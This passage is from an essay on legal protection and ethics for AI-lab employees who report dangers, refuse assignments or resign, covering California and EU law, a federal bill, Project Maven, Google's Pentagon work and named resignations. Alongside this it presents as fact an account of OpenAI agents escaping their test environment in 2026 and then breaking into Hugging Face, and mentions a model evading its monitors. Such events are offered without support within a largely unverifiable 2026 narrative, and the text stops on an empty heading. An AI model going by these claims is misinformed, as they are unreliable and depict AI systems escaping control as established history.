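Securities law can also leave an employee unprotected if she first raises a concern inside the company, as she should under engineering ethics. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect an employee who is fired after telling only her manager. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect employees who report securities fraud internally at publicly traded companies, so employees may gain some protection when their lab goes public.

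### Two Californian laws

Most of the companies that build advanced models are headquartered in California, and LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their employees. It covers private and government workers in every industry. Employers may not retaliate against a worker who has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation and reports it to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Employers also may not adopt policies that prevent such reports.

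The law makes it easier to prove that an employer fired someone for reporting a concern. Once a worker shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case in which the motive is disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Section 1102.5 protects an employee in such a position only if she had reported what she reasonably took to be a breach of the law.

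California partly filled this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It has applied since January 2026. It protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced models if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids them
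- that the company has violated SB 53 itself, for example by misleading the public about such risks

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

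The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with similar duties who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send a monthly update to anyone who uses it. California has therefore turned part of the letter's second principle into law, but not the part about an independent organisation.

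The earlier version of SB 53 that LawAI analysed protected employees and contractors generally, but it required a risk to more than 100 people. The final law lowers that threshold but protects far fewer employees. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who trains a model but has no responsibility for its safety, even though that engineer may be the first person to notice a problem.

The list of harms also leaves strange gaps. LawAI imagines tests showing that a model gives terrorists very good advice on conventional explosives. Hundreds of people might die as a result, but explosives aren't on the list, so an employee who reported the results probably wouldn't have SB 53's protection.

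The evaluator whose lab cut its four-week safety test to one week would be in a stronger position, partly because assessing risk is her job. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so if the framework included the four-week test, cutting it short may be a violation. Falsely claiming to have completed the test may be another. She could then report the lab to the attorney general without showing that the model is dangerous.

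It is much less clear that SB 53 would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned an official in late May 2026 that agents were getting out of their test environment. The agents were escaping control, which is one of the harms the law lists. But the employee would also have needed reason to expect dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and even the later attack on Hugging Face killed nobody.

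### The European rules

A 2019 European Union directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The EU opened an online tool for reporting such breaches securely in late 2025.

The Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A company that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law, even if no rule forbids its specific conduct. As a result, the Act leaves far fewer serious dangers legal than American law does.

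Unlike the Californian laws, the directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker may go public if she has reported to the authorities, whether or not she reported internally first, and they have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to think that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with it. This resembles the letter's fourth principle, but it relies on a deadline and a legal test rather than the employee's own sense that the process has failed, so Achiam's objection has much less force against it.

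Member states put the directive into effect through their own laws and courts. A researcher in Paris can rely on it fairly confidently, but one in San Francisco who sent a report to Brussels would struggle to use it against an American employer that fired her.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect people who report security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, so a memo like Aschenbrenner's about foreign spies would probably qualify. It would also cover reports of federal crimes and other violations involving AI, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of victims.

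The bill would let employees take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors, according to *S. 1792*, a summary on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. If the company retaliated, they could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue in federal court. Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* reports that they could get their jobs back, along with twice their lost pay and compensation for other harm. No employment contract could waive these rights or force an employee to settle the dispute in private arbitration. This rule would have prevented OpenAI from using its old exit agreements against anyone who made a protected report.

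Courts applying the phrase "substantial and specific" in the law for federal employees have asked how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, note that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. But the phrase excludes vague fears, such as a belief that AI will probably go badly wrong within ten years. An employee who can show that a named model keeps escaping its test environment has probably identified a specific danger. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, doubts that the idea of public health would clearly cover less familiar risks, such as extremely persuasive AI.

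Whether contractors would get this protection is uncertain. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists independent contractors among the people the bill covers. Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a later version, which Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Covering contractors could matter because outside testers often see a model's failures first.

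Few people openly oppose protecting AI whistleblowers. Twenty-two organisations wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee that handles the bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. LawAI found that even people in the industry who usually oppose regulation objected less to protecting whistleblowers. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was nonetheless still pending on November 5, Legal 500 reports.

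Congress has been slow with AI bills in general. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was using the same procedure for a bill on AI "kill switches". *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he said in September that passing an AI bill before the November elections "would be impossible", and that it probably would be afterwards too. Democrats then won both houses. On December 1 Congress was still arguing over what to put in the defence bill, with much of the attention on exports of AI chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

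If the whistleblower bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who thinks Congress has fallen far behind on AI, is likely to chair the committee that would receive it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

A different federal bill could weaken the protection Californians already have. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53's whistleblower provisions might also disappear unless Congress wrote equivalents. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since been reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws.

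### What the labs publish

A company can promise its employees more than the law requires. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI lab to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had released some details and committed to publishing the rest. Google and Meta did not answer when Transformer asked in late 2025 whether they would publish theirs.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, public since October 2024, forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. But Transformer found that it offers few specific guarantees. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if a complaint led to a lawsuit. AIWI says the ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees could not enforce.

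The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades labs on whether they have said publicly that their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements don't prevent whistleblowing about safety. In the scores AIWI reproduces, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0.

These scores measure a company's written policies, which may differ from how it treats people. OpenAI had the most complete public policy in the industry when it fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and the two sides still disagree about what its rules allowed. A published policy at least gives employees and outsiders specific rules to hold the company to.

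Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how often employees use their internal channels and what happens to the reports. These figures would be more informative than a policy, but they could be hard to interpret, since a year without reports could mean that nobody was worried or that nobody trusted the channel. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a letter from its lawyers demanding that the group stop.

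Companies fear that a generous policy would let any unhappy employee describe a leak as whistleblowing. They would address that fear better with a policy that specifies exactly what employees may disclose and to whom than by saying nothing.

### One report, three recipients

In a hypothetical case, a tester at a large AI lab in San Francisco finds that a new model gives effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The lab publishes an accurate summary of her results. Its safety framework allows release if the lab monitors users closely, so it plans to go ahead. She thinks the monitoring will miss too much, and the danger is grave, but the lab has broken no law.

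She starts with her manager and the internal channel. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her, since she isn't alleging that anyone has broken a law. SB 53 does, because assessing such risks is her job and a biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. If the engineer at the next desk raised the same concern, the lab could probably fire him for it without violating either law. Because she can report the concern more safely, he would do better to give her his evidence, and she has an additional reason to pass it on.

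When the lab doesn't change its plans, she writes to the attorney general. SB 53 protects this disclosure too. She should not write to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, because although it collects reports of AI safety incidents, it isn't on the list of recipients for employees' protected disclosures. She should also leave out training methods, because the federal immunity for trade secrets covers reports of suspected lawbreaking and she doesn't suspect any.

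The attorney general may be unable to help even if he believes her report. He can seek penalties from a company that violates SB 53, but the act gives him no power to stop a lawful release, which is what she wants. He could ask the lab difficult questions or alert federal officials. She has taken her report to an authority who can legally receive it, which Applegate didn't attempt, but the FAA could have done more for Applegate than the attorney general can do for her.

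Finally she calls a newspaper. Neither of the two Californian laws protects her here, and the federal bill wouldn't either. If she only comments on results the lab has already published, she breaks no promise of confidentiality, but Californian employers can dismiss most workers for any reason the law doesn't forbid. If the lab fires her, she could sue on the ground that the dismissal violated a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer can seldom predict how such a case will end. Labour law may help if she acts with colleagues. If she gives the reporter confidential test results, the lab can sue her as well as fire her.

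So the law stops protecting her just when she has tried everything else. Giving the newspaper interview is still clearly morally permissible, because she has given the lab and the state a fair chance, she is revealing no secrets, and people can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard about. It is harder to say whether she has a duty to give it, since she would be risking her job to add an expert's opinion to facts that are already public. If the lab had kept the results secret, her warning would be much more valuable, and she would be obliged to take a greater risk to give it.

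### How a good channel changes the duty

A reliable channel ought to strengthen the duty to report, because an employee who can report safely sacrifices less and can expect to do more good if her report is likely to lead to action. In the earlier example, a warning with a one in ten chance of success was worth giving only if the danger was at least 33 percent likely. If better staff and stronger powers raise an official's chance of averting the danger to one in two, the threshold for reporting to him falls to about 9 percent. An employee with a moderate worry could then no longer reasonably keep it to herself.

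The same channel weakens the case for going public. Suppose a newspaper story would also have had a one in ten chance of averting the danger. If the official would avert it half the time anyway, the story can help only in the other half, so its chance of making the difference falls to one in twenty. This raises the threshold for going to the newspaper from 33 percent to 50 percent.

Both effects depend on what makes the channel reliable. If a hotline protects an employee's identity but leads to no action, she risks little by using it, so she probably should, but she has little reason to wait long for an answer. If a regulator could fix the problem but his office leaks names, she has a strong reason not to go to the press instead, yet she may not have a duty to approach him if her employer is likely to find out. In the tester's case, California's attorney general is closer to the hotline,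 because he can protect her better than he can protect the public.

If a channel fails, the employee should ask why. If competent investigators examined the model and concluded that it is safe, she should become less confident that it is dangerous. If they never opened her file, she has learned nothing about the model, and the case for a public warning returns to its former strength. Companies are right to expect employees to respect an honest investigation that rejects their concerns, but they can't expect this when no one has investigated.

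LawAI suggests that an official channel would reassure companies about their secrets, especially if it were the only route the law protected. That arrangement would be reasonable if the office receiving the reports were fast and powerful. If it were slow and weak, the law would be sending worried employees to wait on an office that could do little. Transformer offers some evidence that most whistleblowers need little encouragement to use official channels. Its writer, who has worked with many of them, finds that they nearly always try those channels first and go to journalists as a last resort. He never meets those whose first report solved the problem, so official channels may work more often than his experience suggests.

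Any deadline for an official response has to suit the danger. The European directive normally allows three months, which would be too long for many problems with AI. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after the first warning signs.

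## Refusing assignments: Project Maven and military AI

An employee who has tried every safe channel can still stop doing the work. Refusing an assignment doesn't require her to reveal secrets or accuse anyone in public. She may refuse to avoid taking part in something wrong, to stop the project, or to avoid work that she can't do safely. Her reason determines how open she has to be and whether the refusal has to achieve anything.

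### Three reasons to refuse

An engineer who only wants to avoid taking part in wrongdoing succeeds as soon as she stops doing the task, even if the project continues without her. She needs good grounds for thinking the work is wrong, and she has to be consistent. If she refuses to train a model that picks out bombing targets but agrees to label its training images, she is still helping to pick out targets.

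An employee who refuses an assignment doesn't have to make a public statement, but she should normally be open with her manager. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called disobeying an order on grounds of conscience "conscientious refusal" if the authorities know about it, and suggested "conscientious evasion" if the person hides it. Evasion may be excusable when open refusal would mean prison. In an office, evasion usually means pretending to be busy or doing the job badly, which deceives colleagues who rely on the work.

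It is harder to say how closely a task must be tied to a wrong before an employee is entitled to refuse it. British law lets medical staff refuse to participate in abortions. Two Catholic midwives in Glasgow argued that this right covered supervising colleagues who cared for women having abortions, but in 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that it covered only hands-on work. A person may reasonably object to more than that, but no employer could function if staff could refuse every task connected to something they oppose.

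Refusing in order to stop a project requires more than refusing only to avoid taking part in it. The people in charge must know about the refusal, because they won't change a plan in response to an objection they haven't heard. The refusal also needs some chance of working, at least as part of a larger effort. And because it is meant to change what other people do, it needs a better justification than a personal moral objection.

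An engineer can refuse work because it is unsafe without objecting to its purpose. She might support the army and still decline to install a targeting system that nobody has tested in bad weather. Engineering codes require this kind of refusal. She has to tell her manager and whoever gets the task next what is wrong and what would fix it, since otherwise a colleague may face the same danger. She doesn't need to stop the project, and once someone fixes the problem, she should do the work.

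### Project Maven

The Pentagon, the US defence department, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. Its software picked out vehicles and other objects in the footage for analysts to examine. Google told its staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but internal emails that later reached the press put it at $15 million or more and showed that the company hoped for much more.

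Google called the work non-offensive because people would review whatever the software found. Fortune (2026) describes the analysis as part of how the military chooses targets. Both descriptions can be true, because software that only finds objects such as trucks may still help people decide which ones to bomb.

Many employees learned of the contract from an internal blog post by Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, thought the company would have crossed a significant line if it had been able to do such work without internal dissent. The news site Gizmodo made the contract public in March 2018.

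Staff then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. Managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The staff replied that once the military had the software, it could easily be used to help with those tasks. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by early April, and about 4,000 eventually did.

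Nine engineers in Google's cloud division, far fewer people than had signed the letter, went further by refusing to do work that Google wanted. Managers had asked them to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates computers holding sensitive data from other networks. An air gap is harmless in itself, and a hospital might use one, but Google needed it to compete for secret military work. Google postponed the feature after the engineers refused, according to press reports that June.

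About a dozen employees resigned over Maven, according to a Gizmodo report that Gray (2018) relayed in May in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

A week later Pichai published a set of AI Principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The weapons rule might not have excluded Maven, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of its software was to sort video.

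### What came after

Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, continued the work on Maven after Google left. Palantir's Maven Smart Systems now helps military staff identify possible targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google employees who wanted to keep out of the project succeeded, but those who wanted to stop it only changed one company's conduct for a few years. The effect on Google was still substantial. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles.

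In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. On April 16, 2024, workers held sit-ins against the contract at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week. The workers' group put the eventual number at about 50, HR NEWS reports, and Google confirmed further dismissals. The company said everyone it fired had been directly involved in disruption inside its buildings and that other employees had felt threatened. Some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the offices.

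If Google's account is right, the company did not fire these workers for refusing work. Occupying an office may keep colleagues from doing their jobs, which an engineer who declines her own task does not do. If the fired workers are right that many of them never went inside, Google punished those people for little more than supporting a protest.

The protesters had grounds to worry about Nimbus but no proof of a particular wrong. TIME had seen an unsigned draft contract in which Google billed Israel's defence ministry for more than $1 million of consulting, but found no evidence that the ministry was using Google's cloud to choose targets. *The Intercept*, a news site, later reported that a Google lawyer had warned before the bid that the company would have "almost no ability to sue" Israel over permitted uses. The employees' worry was enough to justify declining to work on Nimbus, because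 a company can't fairly demand proof of misuse that it has little power to investigate itself. Accusing a colleague of helping to kill civilians would have required better evidence.

That May, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its staff, wrote that contracts with military organisations violated the AI Principles. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. On February 4, 2025, the company removed the principles' prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to an essay in Transformer by Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind. That claim is hard to believe, because the principles had just lost their main prohibitions. DeepMind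 had also pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, calling the agreement an amendment to an existing contract. Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, and those who signed openly included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers argued that Google could keep clear of the harms they feared only by rejecting all classified work. Current and former employees told Fortune that tech workers had lost much of the leverage they had in 2018.

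Turner had tried to change the deal's terms rather than prevent it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* he recalls sending Hassabis a counteroffer that experts in military and surveillance law had praised. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Managers had insisted to Turner that Google wouldn't sign the deal, and he left when it did.

Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but people disagree about how effective this restriction is. In *AI #166*, Zvi says that Google also promised to change or remove safety barriers on request, and he thinks the agreement has no exceptions that would work in practice. The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation, particularly if the Pentagon decides what it means.

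### Sofia Liguori's stoppage and resignation

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her role as she learned about Nimbus. She helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February 2026. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she took sick leave and holiday to stop working for a time, which she called a personal sick-out.

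Taking holiday and sick leave kept Liguori away from the work for a while, but it was an awkward way to refuse, because a manager who sees only the leave record can't tell that anyone is objecting. It was also very unlikely to stop a project, and Liguori later decided that stronger action had been necessary. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, as quoted by HR NEWS.

She resigned in October. In a farewell letter, "Stay Human", she wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to do more good than harm. Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026) quotes her saying she could not in good faith promote AI as a benefit to humanity while her company was complicit in a genocide. A United Nations commission of inquiry has accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects the charge, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians.

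Liguori's work on improving power grids did not help an army choose targets, so it was only distantly connected to the conduct she condemned. She seems to have meant that admirable projects like hers gave the company a good reputation while it did other things. That contribution is real but weak, and a rule as narrow as the one in the midwives' case would not have excused her from the work. She could still reasonably leave over it, because employees don't have to prove complicity to change jobs.

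A Google spokesperson replied that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes complying with its AI principles. The company also has channels where staff can safely raise concerns, and it forbids retaliation, according to Paul (2026) in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*. The reply describes how Google approves contracts but doesn't address the concern of Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who also resigned that October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them.

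Liguori also made her employment contract public. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the contract barred DeepMind's researchers for life from disparaging the company, and that the company is now looking at amending such clauses. These clauses make open refusal risky, since an employee can hardly explain her objection to the public without criticising her employer.

DeepMind staff who want a union are asking for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Such a right would have worked well in 2018, when Maven was a separate project with its own team. It is harder to apply to Gemini, because the same model can be used by students and on classified networks, and anyone who improves it improves it for both. An engineer who wants no part in military AI might have to refuse most of her job, which helps explain why several of Google's objectors resigned.

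### Who decides on defence

Many people think that employees should not obstruct a defence contract, because voters elect, and can vote out, the people who decide how a democracy defends itself. The 4,000 employees who signed the Maven letter were about 5 percent of Google's workforce. Even a unanimous workforce would have had no mandate to set American defence policy, because nobody had elected them.

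Democracies may also need these tools. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, it argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help governments with national security. Liguori told *The Intercept* that many of her colleagues accept a version of this argument, in which the West has to defend itself against Russia and China. Better software might also save civilians. An analyst who has watched drone footage all night can mistake a farmer's truck for a military one, and a good model might catch the error. If the most scrupulous engineers refuse to build such software, the work will be left to people with fewer scruples.

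Speed can undo that benefit. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, a person can hardly check them for errors. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed Project Maven, has questioned whether the military is adopting AI too fast to test it properly. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, defended the pace by saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". But these disagreements are about how to use the tools, and they don't show that a democracy should do without them.

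The objection about mandates is strongest against leaks of classified documents, which override an elected government's decision to keep them secret. An engineer who only declines to work on a classified contract is deciding how to spend her own working time, and the government can still get its software from someone else. Many democracies have let even conscripts refuse to fight, and an engineer at a private company has a much weaker obligation to serve than a conscript.

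American law makes the same distinction. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, but it exempts employment contracts. So an elected government can compel Google to supply something but cannot compel a particular engineer to build it.

This defence justifies refusing to take part in a wrong better than it justifies trying to stop a project. The Maven letter asked for a permanent policy that would also have bound colleagues who were happy to do military work. If employees at every capable company won such a policy, the government would have no company to hire, and a few thousand specialists would have settled a question that belongs to voters. People who welcome that result might object if engineers with the opposite politics refused to let any company build software for a public health agency.

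However, Google's executives weren't elected either, and they joined Maven, left it and returned to military work without asking the public. Staff who press a company not to sell something are trying to influence a private decision, which is much less than a veto over the state. The government also had other suppliers in 2026. Anthropic insisted on limits covering autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which discourages others from doing business with it. On May 1 the Pentagon still announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Employees can fairly campaign against a contract as long as the government remains free to buy elsewhere or change the law, but the campaign becomes harder to defend as that freedom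 shrinks.

An election also gives a government less authority over some refusers than others. Liguori, an Italian in London, is not a citizen of either country whose military she objected to helping, so it is hard to see why those countries' voters should decide what she builds. Winning an election also doesn't make every use of a weapon lawful. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who resigned in June 2026, argued that the phrase "any lawful purpose" meant little when the current American government had repeatedly violated international law. If he is right about the violations, the government can't rebut him by citing its election.

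Refusing unsafe work hardly challenges democratic authority. Voters and their representatives can decide that the army should have an AI system, but their decision doesn't make the system work. Kirsch said that current models were "not robust enough" for military use, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. An official who wants a reliable weapon should want to hear such warnings from the people who build the models, and should worry if those people feel unable to give them.

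### Refusing to train a model nobody can control

An AI lab might assign an engineer to the main training run of a model that she believes nobody will be able to control. If she refuses, the argument from democratic mandates is weaker against her than against the Maven protesters. An army that buys a targeting tool at least intends to control it, whereas no electorate has asked for a model that escapes everyone's control. The lab can reply that elected governments know about the risk and let the work continue. But those governments have only permitted the work, not required it, so she doesn't interfere with a public decision by declining.

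Competition with rival countries is also a better reason to build missiles than to build an AI model that nobody can control. A missile that works as intended may protect the country that has it, even from an enemy with the same missile, but a country gains no advantage from being first to build an uncontrollable model. If an employee refused to work on a model for this reason, her employers would reply that she hasn't shown it will be uncontrollable. They expect to control it and would rather build it themselves than leave it to a less careful rival. That reply is fair if she has only a general fear of powerful AI. It is much weaker if the lab's own tests show the previous model evading its monitors and nobody has found out why.

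Someone who declined to work on Maven because she opposed drone warfare could hold that view whatever the software's error rate. But an engineer who refuses because she thinks a model is uncontrollable is making a factual prediction, and equally competent colleagues may have evidence against it. She should therefore tell her manager which result would change her mind, such as a month of tests in which the monitors catch every attempted escape. If the model passes and she trusts the tests, she should reconsider.

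For her, refusing because the work is wrong and refusing because it is unsafe are almost the same. In military work, an engineer can refuse to build a weapon they consider perfectly reliable, or approve of a weapon's purpose but refuse because it is unreliable. An uncontrollable model, however, is wrong to build because it is unsafe. Her refusal therefore has to meet the stricter requirements of both reasons, which means she needs good evidence and has to warn whoever takes over the task.

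One engineer's refusal will seldom stop a training run, so she shouldn't rely on stopping it as her main justification. Palantir was ready to work on Maven after Google left, and another engineer or lab may be ready to take over this work too. Because refusing to monitor a model can increase the danger, she could decline the training run and offer to work on the monitoring instead.

Liguori told Democracy Now! that talk of agents "going rogue" shifts attention away from "a specific human choice", the choice to put AI into military systems without firm limits. It can have that effect, and an executive may be more comfortable discussing a hypothetical escape than a signed contract. But training a model that nobody can control is also a human choice, and the engineer assigned to the training run is one of the people making it. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso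 dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) reports that Kirsch thought Google's oversight inadequate both for classified military work and for safely developing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

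## Resigning or staying

Several of Google's objectors resigned because refusing military work would have meant refusing most of their jobs. An employee who thinks AI is becoming too dangerous has the same difficulty, since nearly everything an AI lab does either makes its models more capable or helps pay for new ones. She has to decide whether to leave or stay and argue.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a declining organisation *exit* and trying to change it from inside *voice*. An employee who uses voice can explain to managers what is wrong, while one who leaves may show them only that she was unhappy. Managers also listen more closely to a critic who might leave. But if the people who care most leave first, hardly anyone remains to complain. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railways stayed inefficient while losing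 business to trucks, because the customers most likely to protest had switched and the government covered the railways' losses.

### George the chemist

An employee who is thinking of leaving will often hear that someone else would do the work anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. He imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. His wife supports the family, which strains them all. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will continue regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to another young chemist who will pursue it with more zeal.

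If only outcomes count, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons research will go more slowly. His effect on the research is only the difference between what he and his replacement would do. If his keener rival would do in two years what would take George 30 months, then by declining George adds the equivalent of six months of his own work to the weapons research.

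Williams thought this answer was wrong because it leaves out that George himself would be doing the research. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what we fail to stop others from doing. George has built his life partly on his opposition to these weapons. If only outcomes count, he has to set that opposition aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better result. Williams considered this an attack on George's integrity.

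But if the rival perfects a nerve gas a year sooner than George would have, its victims could complain that George put his conscience before their safety. Williams makes a good case that George may refuse even if his refusal makes things slightly worse. His argument is less convincing when many lives depend on who takes the job.

Senior AI researchers are probably harder to replace than George was. Labs would hardly offer them hundreds of millions of dollars if equally good people were available. Suppose a senior researcher resigns, and her lab takes six months to replace her with someone two-thirds as productive. Over the two years after she leaves, the lab gets the equivalent of 12 months of her work instead of 24, so it loses half of what she would have contributed. If she joins a rival lab, however, the industry may lose nothing. She may also become easier to replace as AI systems take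 over more of the research.

The same calculation gives a safety researcher a reason to stay. If she is equally hard to replace, half of her safety work will go undone when she leaves. So the better an employee is at her job, the more it matters whether that job makes models more dangerous or safer.

AI labs also use the older chemist's argument to justify their work. They say powerful AI is coming anyway and that a careful company should build it before a careless one does. But a lab that speeds up gives every other lab a reason to do the same, whereas George would not make his rival any keener by taking the job.

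### The employee who always finds a reason to stay

An employee who stays can still influence decisions and keeps her access to information. If she resigns, she stops learning about new models the day she leaves, and what she knows may be out of date within months.

Safety work may also lapse when the people responsible for it leave. The Obsolete Newsletter reports that OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team in 2024 as Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years. This is weak evidence that he should have stayed, because a company that no longer wants a team may disband it even if its leader stays.

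Hirschman saw that people can find it especially hard to leave an organisation that endangers the public. They can't escape the danger by resigning, and the worse the organisation behaves, the more important it seems to stay and prevent something even worse. He had in mind officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's government.

James Thomson, who had been one of those officials, described in a 1968 essay how they kept quiet about one decision to save their influence for the next. He called this the effectiveness trap. Open dissent could also lose its effect. George Ball, a senior diplomat, argued against the war so regularly that his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. They heard him out, felt they had been fair to the other side, and escalated the war.

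An AI employee can easily fall into the same trap, because each new model is more powerful than the last and her influence always seems about to matter more. She can protect herself by writing down now what would make her leave, such as her lab releasing a model that had failed its own safety test, and showing the note to a friend outside the company. She can also list the lab's decisions that she has changed in the past year. If she can't think of any, she may mainly be reassuring people that someone responsible works there.

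### The departure that only removes a critic

Leaving ends an employee's contribution to work she thinks is wrong and lets her speak more freely, though her promise of confidentiality still binds her. Giving up a well-paid job also makes her more believable, but it is evidence only that she is sincere, and she could still be mistaken.

Her departure may also help the managers she disagreed with. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left that year. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If he was right, the remaining safety researchers were losing many of their allies when they needed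 them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

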